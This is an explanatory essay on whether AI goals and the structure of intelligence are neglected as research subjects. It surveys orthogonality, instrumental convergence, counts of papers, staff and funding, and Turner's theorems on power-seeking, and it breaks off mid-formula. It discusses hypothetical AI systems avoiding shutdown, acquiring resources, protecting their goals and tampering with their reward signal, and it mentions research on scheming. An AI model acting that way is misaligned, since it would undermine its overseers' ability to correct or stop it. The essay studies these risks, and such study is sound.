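# Are the goals and structure of advanced AI being studied, and should donors fund specialist safety research?

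## The questions, and the claim that nobody studies them

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. For most of its short history, the field consisted of a few small institutes and some online forums, and its advocates cited its small size as a reason to fund it. They said hardly anyone was studying what goals very capable AI systems would have, or what intelligence consists of and how it grows. They argued that donors should pay specialists to study these questions because so much depended on the answers.

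The question of what a system would want is about its motivations, meaning the goals, preferences or stable dispositions that best explain its behaviour. Developers mostly do not write these in by hand. They reward a system for doing well during training, and it can end up pursuing something other than what they intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes a game in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and in an environment full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. That did no harm, but the same question arises for a system that can run a company or rewrite its own software. Would it keep the goals its developers trained it for in situations they had never tested? Would it seek power over people while pursuing its goals?

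Other questions concern the structure of intelligence. A program can beat every human at chess yet be unable to plan a holiday, so intelligence may not be measurable on a single scale. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will look like many separate services, each doing a bounded task, with no general agent among them. Richard Ngo replies that many complex tasks do not split neatly into parts.

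How fast intelligence can grow is just as unclear. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early review by a charity evaluator, points to evidence on both sides. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. But evolution turned our hominid ancestors into humans in relatively little time, with enormous effects on the rest of the planet, so a modest gain in ability may sometimes change a great deal. Speed also matters for motivations, because if ability jumped, developers would have little chance to find and correct a bad goal in a weak system before they had a strong one.

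### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two theses shaped the early debate about AI motivations, and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave both their standard form. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent values for its own sake. Intelligence here is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

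Bostrom's simplest case is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A more intelligent version would count better, and it may invent new sensors or find errors in its earlier totals, but better planning would give it no reason to change its goal. Some philosophers would call such a machine irrational. Bostrom can grant that, because an agent can be irrational and still plan as well as anyone. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans well but does not mind any agony that falls on a future Tuesday.

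This thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system whatever goal they chose. The thesis also leaves open which goals real developers will produce. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. This version also leaves open how common such agents would be.

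Critics of the orthogonality thesis often dispute how common intelligent machines with strange goals would be. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on decisions that machines make in science fiction, reports data that appear to challenge the thesis because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make a machine obsessed with paperclips unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Even if both are right about the minds that tend to arise, the sand-counter remains possible, so the thesis as Bostrom worded it survives. The objections weaken the further step from "possible" to "likely enough to worry about", which orthogonality never supplied. In the wider argument, as Tarsney sets it out in *Will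 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the role of the thesis is to show that nobody can infer a system's decent goals from its intelligence alone.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Take a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it stays switched on and gets more computers, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire hardware, although nobody gave it either aim. The same is true if its goal involves sand or paperclips instead of pi. It also has a reason to protect its final goal, since a future version of itself with a different goal would neglect pi. Bostrom allows exceptions to this last point. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, or drop part of them because storing that part takes more resources than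 it justifies.

Tarsney puts the idea in mathematical form by giving an agent a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and assuming that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Since nobody knows the agent's final goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome. Roughly, a means is convergent if an agent drawn in this way is more likely than not to pursue it. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to outcome A and the other to a room where it can choose between B and C. It takes the second door unless A is its favourite, so it keeps its options open with a probability of two in three, whatever A, B and C are.

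Real choices are rarely this simple, and Tarsney proves that options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. The claim that power is a convergent goal therefore has some truth but may predict little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that puts every outcome within reach is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent's goal.

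Thorstad points to a different gap. An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that does pursue some power need not pursue so much that it permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe needs agents with no such competing concerns, or with concerns too weak to hold them back. Burden et al. report a related objection from Ben Garfinkel, that counting possible designs is a poor guide to which designs people will choose. Most ways to design an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all shut, but airliners fly with their windows shut because engineers choose that design.

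These objections point to missing steps in the argument, but they do not show that capable systems won't seek power. Tarsney says the same about earlier criticism by Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. People have to study the systems that companies build to find out whether those systems acquire such tendencies, which makes the complaint about neglect relevant.

### How the claim of neglect arose

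The worry predates the field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a more intelligent one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to find this idea very interesting, but in practice they had not. Most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular media.

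The first dedicated institute came out of that world. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden et al., it first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned to studying the safety problems that such a system would pose. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, the year GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a critique of it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with AI as one of several concerns.

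Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said one of the book's objectives was to draw attention to the importance of successful AI. Writing for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he called research on controlling superintelligence "tiny but burgeoning" and wanted top minds to join the field early, so that they would already be there when the problem became clearer. He thought the field most needed talent in mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy.

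GiveWell's August 2015 review gave figures for how "tiny" the field was. The Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million, and MIRI took in about $1.24 million in 2014. Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, to distribute to researchers. The institute received more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. That is some evidence that a lack of money was holding work back, though a new fund attracts weak proposals as well as strong ones. GiveWell also noted that people with substantial expertise in machine learning had done very little of the existing work. GiveWell described its review as shallow, but it gave concrete details about who was working on the problem, and "almost nobody" was a fair summary at the time.

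### Alexander's argument of 2015

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the case for acting on this neglect one of its most compact forms in "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work", which he posted on 29 May 2015. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *SSC Discussion*, reproduces its five premises. In paraphrase:

1. If humanity does not blow itself up, it will eventually create human-level AI.
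2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. AI of that kind will eventually overpower humanity to the point where human existence depends on its having goals aligned with ours.
4. People can do useful research now that improves the chances of getting those goals right.
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because waiting for a clear and present need is unwise.

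Alexander put more than 95% on each of the first three premises and around 50% on each of the last two. Multiplying these figures as if the premises were independent gives about a one in five chance that all of them are true. But premise 5 assumes premise 4, so the joint probability could be closer to a half.

One commenter in the thread called premise 1 misleading because a person could think it 99% likely that humanity destroys itself before building strong AI, accept the premise, and still see no reason to worry about AI now. The commenter also thought most disagreement was really about dates. Another replied that doubters more often reject the idea that AI would want to hurt anyone, and the first commenter conceded the point.

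Alexander's confidence in premise 3 looks too high. He presented the first three premises as extrapolations of existing trends, but no existing trend shows that an AI far cleverer than people could overpower them. GiveWell, which took the risk seriously, listed that step among its uncertainties. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence also matter here because they are the reasons for thinking that alignment would not happen by itself, and they have the gaps already described.

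Against premise 4, readers of Alexander's blog offered an analogy with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve that problem in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies could not read them. Alexander answered that the task in 2015 was to work out what broad category of problem people faced, and that early thinkers had already made progress on this. His best example was wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards tampers with the reward signal and gives up on the task. Any reward-driven learner might do this, and people can see that without knowing a future machine's design. His answer is fair but limited, because spotting a problem early is much easier than solving it early. For premise 5, he relied on arguments about timing, including that AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to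 start working on the problem at that point.

None of the five premises mentions neglect or specifies who should do the research or pay for it. The claim of neglect was made in an aside that Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single boxing match as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

### Three claims in one

The case for funding specialists combines three claims: the questions are unstudied, more study would help, and donors should pay dedicated experts to do it. People tend to accept or reject all three together, although each can be true while the next is false.

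Turing's locked box shows that a question can go unstudied because nobody yet knows how to begin, in which case more study may not help. Almost nobody in 1945 was working on how to secure a worldwide network of computers, but a well-funded institute might have spent ten years producing advice about punch cards that was no use for securing such a network.

More study could also be worthwhile and still be a poor use of donors' money. Companies that sell AI have their own reasons to learn whether it does what customers ask, and might pay for the work themselves. The same money might do more good if spent on fighting malaria. Money also might not be what the field lacks. Alexander reported that some people in the field thought money was no longer scarce after Musk's gift, and he guessed that the shortage was of able people in philosophy, mathematics, AI and neuroscience. Even if money is short,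 a full-time specialist may be the wrong person to fund. Given GiveWell's finding about expertise, a donor in 2015 could reasonably have preferred to pay for a few months of an established machine-learning researcher's time.

Paying experts can be worthwhile even if their subject is not neglected. Thousands of scientists study cancer, and another good laboratory may still be worth its cost. This matters because it is no longer literally true that nobody studies the goals and structure of advanced AI. By 2026 Thorstad could list in a footnote non-profits, government institutes, AI companies, grantmakers and university centres working on existential risk from AI, most of which did not exist when Alexander wrote.

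## How neglect is measured in papers, people and money

People usually measure how neglected a subject is by counting papers, full-time workers or money. In AI safety, all of these have grown so fast that a figure from two years ago can mislead. The counts also depend on how AI safety is defined. A paper on helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs is safety research by some definitions and ordinary engineering by others, and researchers publish far more papers like that than papers on what an AI system would do with power.

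### Dung beetles and human extinction

Bostrom made an early count of academic papers on human extinction for a 2013 paper on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, in August 2012 and found more papers on dung beetles, on snowboarding and on the chemical zinc oxalate than on human extinction. He thought this striking, given how much good might come from studying ways to prevent extinction.

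Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called Bostrom's comparison of beetle papers with extinction papers "amusingly wrong-headed", because any topic will have somebody who makes it their life's work. That explains the beetle papers but doesn't refute Bostrom's point, which requires only that beetle research is less important than extinction research and has more people working on it. His choice of beetles is easier to criticise, because academics write about so many topics that anyone could find one with more papers than human extinction, or just as easily one with fewer.

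The result also depends on the search terms. In *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, repeated the exercise on Google Scholar. For the period since 2018, dung beetles had 1,830 results and human extinction had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the human extinction search raised its count to 940. Adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180, more than double the original count.

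The writer then excluded bare citations from the Google Scholar results, which cut the dung beetle count to 1,080, below the count for human extinction. But in a sample, the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the extinction results were unrelated to human extinction, and including gamma rays in the search had brought in irrelevant physics papers. Papers on dung beetles therefore probably still outnumbered those on human extinction. Even so, the writer thought the totals were a poor measure of overall effort, since governments and others outside universities probably spend far more on preventing extinction than on dung beetles.

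Bostrom noted that much academic work bears on particular existential risks without treating them as such. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, 2025) reports that the literature that does grew from about 10 publications in 2010 to over 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's output is on AI, which comes to roughly forty papers worldwide in 2023. This count understates the amount of relevant research, because most technical research on AI appears at machine-learning conferences, where a paper on alignment need not mention extinction.

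### Safety papers at the AI conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with building weapons of mass destruction. A second pass removed nearly a third of the candidate safety papers because they raised safety only in passing.

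By this measure, the conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, when they accepted 160. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but their share rose only about 13-fold because the total number of accepted papers nearly tripled.

Some of the labels are wrong. A different language model repeated the second pass on a sample and agreed with the original labels in 85% of cases about whether safety was a real aim of the paper. Even two careless judges would often agree, because most candidates pass. However, one of the study's authors read the disputed abstracts and sided with the original labels in 29 of 34 cases. Errors on this scale could change the 2025 total by a few hundred papers, but they could not explain the growth.

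In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) count many more safety papers. They searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from three big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%).

The choice of conferences explains little of the gap. Silva covered about 20,000 papers from 2025, and Chalkidis and Søgaard covered about 18,000. Silva's list of conferences is also longer and includes three ethics conferences and AAAI, a large general conference, so based on venues alone, Silva should have found more safety papers, not fewer.

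Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Chalkidis and Søgaard include work on discrimination, hate speech, violent or sexual content, misinformation and factual errors, as well as malicious uses such as cyberattacks. Silva puts discrimination under ethics and much of the work on truthfulness under reliability. Adding Silva's 1,213 ethics papers for 2025 to the 1,282 safety papers gives 2,495, or 12.4% of the total, which is almost exactly the share that Chalkidis and Søgaard found. The match is partly luck, because nearly a quarter of the ethics papers concern privacy and surveillance, which Chalkidis and Søgaard do not list among their topics. Still, the sum suggests that including the harms that today's systems do to people roughly doubles the size of the field.

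The trend also depends on the definition. On the broad count, safety's share of papers rose by only about a third between 2022 and 2025, presumably because researchers were already writing a lot about bias and toxic text. On the narrow count, it more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

Silva also tested the effect of definitions by comparing labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers. Their definition of safety includes robustness and all research on explaining what models do. Of the 1,882 papers they labelled as safety, Silva's method classed only 27% as safety, about a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning. On ethics, the two methods agreed on 81% of papers. So researchers have a fairly settled idea of what AI ethics is, but not of what AI safety is.

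Both conference studies come from people who think the field overlooks something. Silva checked how often safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named one. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on addiction to AI systems and on skills lost by relying on them, and found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health in 2025. Busy fields often neglect some topics, and AI motivations and the structure of intelligence could be two of them.

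In Silva's breakdown by topic, nearly three quarters of safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Over six years, only 14 papers had scheming and deception as their main topic, and another 37 were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goals and rational action are. The number of agent foundations papers changed little, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew so much.

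These small totals understate the work on motivations. Silva counted each paper under one main topic, so a study that searches a model's internal workings for signs of deception may count as interpretability rather than motivations. Silva also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

Research on goals does not look much more common under an even wider definition of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as a project about existential risk, and they include research on making ordinary systems reliable. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, and 117 more by following citations from eleven influential works.

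They then dropped papers that had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383. That number is the size of a reading list and does not measure the size of the field. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which included research on whether an agent would accept correction and on what happens when it can rewrite its own code.

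Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search missed most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which some safety researchers use as their main outlets. This omission affects counts of research on AI motivations more than counts of research on noisy data, because much of the early thinking about AI goals appeared on forums like these. A count of peer-reviewed papers will therefore tend to understate how much work exists on AI goals.

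### Counting the people

Counting people avoids the problem of where they publish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate. It uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. The 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

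McAleese listed every organisation he knew of, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and published research, and made "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time-equivalent staff. The technical list has 70 organisations and the other list has 49. Many of the 1,100 people counted are not researchers. The other list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. Some of the increase since 2022 comes from a fuller list of organisations.

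The least reliable entries are those for the big AI companies, whose safety staffing outsiders cannot easily check. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates could be too low, because the companies were growing quickly and other staff might work on safety some of the time.

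Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up. In 2022 he had thought that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, but the new data showed more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field for years, his current total was probably also too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%.

Part of the explanation is that the new model gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. McAleese agreed that this made the early figures too high. It also makes growth look too slow. The fitted curve has technical staff growing by 21% a year, whereas going from 300 to 600 in three years takes about 26% a year. But the reader's worry is still valid, because any list made from public information will miss people. Even double the estimate, about 2,200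 FTEs, would be a small profession.

Theorists are again a small fraction of the total. The three active organisations that McAleese classed under agent foundations had eight FTEs between them in 2025. MIRI, the oldest institute in the field, had ten more before its technical research ended in 2024. Other people on the list study related questions under other headings, and one independent researcher appears under "brain-like AGI safety". Still, there is a good case that very few specialists work full-time on the theory of goals and intelligence.

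### Researchers who work on something nearby

Lists of safety organisations leave out academics who study related problems for other reasons. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argues that there are so many of these academics that their contribution matters even if most of their work is irrelevant to safety. Leech declared a conflict of interest as a PhD student. The article was a response to estimates such as one from 2017 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety.

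The argument starts from the overlap between kinds of research. Some research on capabilities also makes current systems safer. For example, a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe. Some research on the safety of current systems will also help with far more advanced ones. If both overlaps exist, part of mainstream AI research is safety research under another name. Leech writes the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, as

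SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research on capabilities, S is the share on short-term safety, CS is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech multiplies SR by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he puts at 84,000 to 103,000. He then assumes that a unit of this adjacent research is worth 80% less than a unit of research aimed at advanced AI.

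In an example with invented values, 90,000 academics devote 90% of their research to capabilities and 2% to short-term safety. Five percent of the capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety research helps in the long term. SR is then 0.65%, or 585 people, who do as much as 117 specialists after the 80% discount. A review of the specialist field, cited by Leech, covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019, so the academics in this example do roughly as much as the specialists.

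But SL, the share of short-term safety research that helps with advanced AI, multiplies everything else in the formula. If SL is only 1%, the 117 drops to about 12. Nobody has measured SL, and people who disagree about Leech's conclusion mostly disagree about SL or about the discount, which has much the same effect.

Leech aimed for a low estimate. He left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and the university centres best known for safety research. He also ignored some advantages of universities, such as their supply of senior researchers who can train others. As a check, he listed nine academic contributions that alignment researchers use, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do.

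One reader thought this check counted against Leech's claim. The nine contributions came from about two decades of academic research, and Leech had named two pieces of specialist research from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. The reader thought that alignment needs focused attention, that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems, and that specialists did about 70% of the useful work. In the invented example, that split implies a discount of about 92% instead of 80%. The academics would then be equivalent to 47 specialists, which is fewer than Leech claimed but not negligible. Another reader could imagine that work on a relevant topic would be anywhere from 10% to 98% less valuable if the researchers didn't know about the larger risk.

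Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted that nearby research contributes, but objected that it does so for every cause. Thousands of academics study animals, for instance, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. If every cause gains equally, counting these gains doesn't change the ranking of causes. Leech answered that the absolute level still matters, because someone planning a career in AI safety needs to know whether thousands of able people are about to arrive. He did not think his estimate removed the case for working on AI safety, and later summed up the post as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

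That seems about right, though it applies unevenly to the two groups of questions. Research on robustness probably reveals little about what goals a very capable system would have. Another reader made the related point that some parts of safety may be necessary and have no substitute, in which case having many people work on one part does not make up for neglecting another. Leech's argument is stronger for the structure of intelligence, because psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning theorists study how minds and learning systems work as their main job, and his model leaves most of them out.

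### What donors have committed

Estimates of spending used to be very small. Leech quotes a 2018 total of $9.09 million, which excluded work on subjects such as transparency or auditing done for reasons other than safety. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world was spending between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing risk from AI.

The largest donor now commits many times that amount. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

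Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and Ord's figure aren't directly comparable, so dividing one by the other, which gives growth of between twentyfold and a hundredfold, doesn't show how much spending has grown. Ord estimated what the whole world spent in a year, while Coefficient Giving reports what one donor promised in a year. A promise can cover several years of work, as with its three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI. Its total also includes field-building, which brings people into the field and may produce no research for some time. Even if only a third of the 2026 commitments paid for work in that year, that third would still be several times Ord's upper figure.

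Other donors are also giving more. The figures below for funders other than Coefficient Giving date from August 2026, and most are estimates based on public statements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
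| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

The columns add up to about $490 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, and Lightcone Commons receives money from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would lower the 2026 total by only $30 million, so this kind of double counting is a minor problem.

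The guesses behind the larger entries matter more. Longview's figure for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion across all its causes will go to what it calls AI resilience. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Funding totals, like paper totals, depend on definitions. Even Coefficient Giving's 2025 total changes to about $400 million if one adds up the public grants listed under two of its funds instead of using its own figure.

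The table omits governments and companies. Government money can also overlap with donations, as when Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders multiply a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then double the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm called Conjecture, this gave about $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). Such estimates are too low if the teams are larger than they look from outside, as McAleese's readers suspected. They also probably miss much of the cost of running experiments on large models.

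Pledges should be counted separately. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the market valued it at $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. The company's 5% would be worth $75 billion at that valuation, and if 3% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed everything in the table for 2026.

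People who pledge money to charity may not give it to AI safety, their shares may lose value, and they can take decades to give the money away. The field has already lost money it expected to receive. The FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded AI safety projects roughly $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donations but says nobody knows how large it will be or when it will come.

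### The comparison with AI companies

Advocates often compare these sums with what companies spend on building AI. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and chips, and the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 is well under 1% of that. Bostrom made a broader comparison, now out of date, in a 2016 talk that Leech quotes. He said that any one of the hundreds of companies he passed when driving into a city, perhaps one planning a publicity campaign for a razor blade, had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety.

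The ratio is some evidence about priorities. It also suggests that outside researchers can't examine everything the companies build, since a few thousand people with modest computing budgets have to keep up with far larger organisations. It is much weaker evidence that safety research lacks money, because most of the companies' spending goes on buildings, electricity and hardware that also serve ordinary customers. Inspecting a building likewise costs far less than constructing it, which doesn't show that inspection is underfunded. If the companies doubled their spending on data centres next year, the ratio would halve, even though safety researchers would have as much money as before.

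The ratio also counts all of the companies' spending as non-safety spending. Some of that money pays for safety teams, and some pays for training models to follow instructions, which makes them easier to sell and may also make them safer. Whether that training counts as safety research again depends on the definition.

A commenter on McAleese's estimate thought 1,100 people was very few compared with the number who work on climate change. McAleese replied that such comparisons can support almost any conclusion, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and discovering the law of gravitation took one. Donors need to know how much useful work still needs funding. Coefficient Giving reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own growth depends mainly on staff time.

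## What is now known about what AI systems want

Since 2019, researchers studying AI goals have proved theorems about power-seeking, measured the preferences of commercial models, traced some bad behaviour to gaps in training, and investigated a case in which a model attacked real people. Almost none of this work existed when Alexander made his argument in 2015. Progress has been uneven, though, and researchers still know very little about what would happen to the goals of systems far more capable than today's.

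### Why many goals might lead to power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have basic "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, almost regardless of their goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence is a later version of this idea. Both arguments were informal, and critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun suspected that people who feared power-hungry machines were imagining them as human.

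*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the idea mathematically, without assuming that machines resemble people. It uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model has states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

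Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle in either a library or a garden. Its reward depends only on which of these three states it ends up in. If the states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, there are six possible reward functions.

| Off | Library | Garden | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
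| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, the same odds as with Tarsney's two doors, for a reason that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a reward function makes "off" the best end state, swapping the values of "off" and "library" makes the library best, so the agent should go right. Every reward function that favours going left therefore has a partner that favours going right. The reward functions that make the garden best also favour going right, and they are not paired with any that favour going left.

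The central theorem extends this to a large class of environments. Roughly, suppose the end states an agent can reach after one action include a copy of those it can reach after another, and the two sets do not overlap. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This version applies to agents that care only about their average reward over the very long run.

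The theorem is relevant to shutdown because a system that is turned off is usually stuck in a single state, while one that stays on can still reach many. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

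The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the value of each end state in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The position on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only one third, compared with two thirds for the second. Seeking power can waste time when an agent can already achieve its goal without it.

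Other limits matter more in practice. The theorem gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but developers do not choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows also applies. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

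An agent's goal can also differ from its reward function. The agent that learned to collect keys was rewarded for opening chests, so a theorem about its reward would have been little help in predicting its behavior. Omohundro's idea has now been made precise, mostly by academics, and it holds for a certain kind of ideal agent. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real model resembles that agent.

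### Whether models have stable preferences

An agent can only pursue a goal consistently if it ranks outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

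If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a hat, it should also prefer the parrot to the hat. A model that chose by coin toss would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time, and the rate fell sharply as models got larger.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function. They assumed that the value a model gives to an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with an average of μ(x) and a spread of σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

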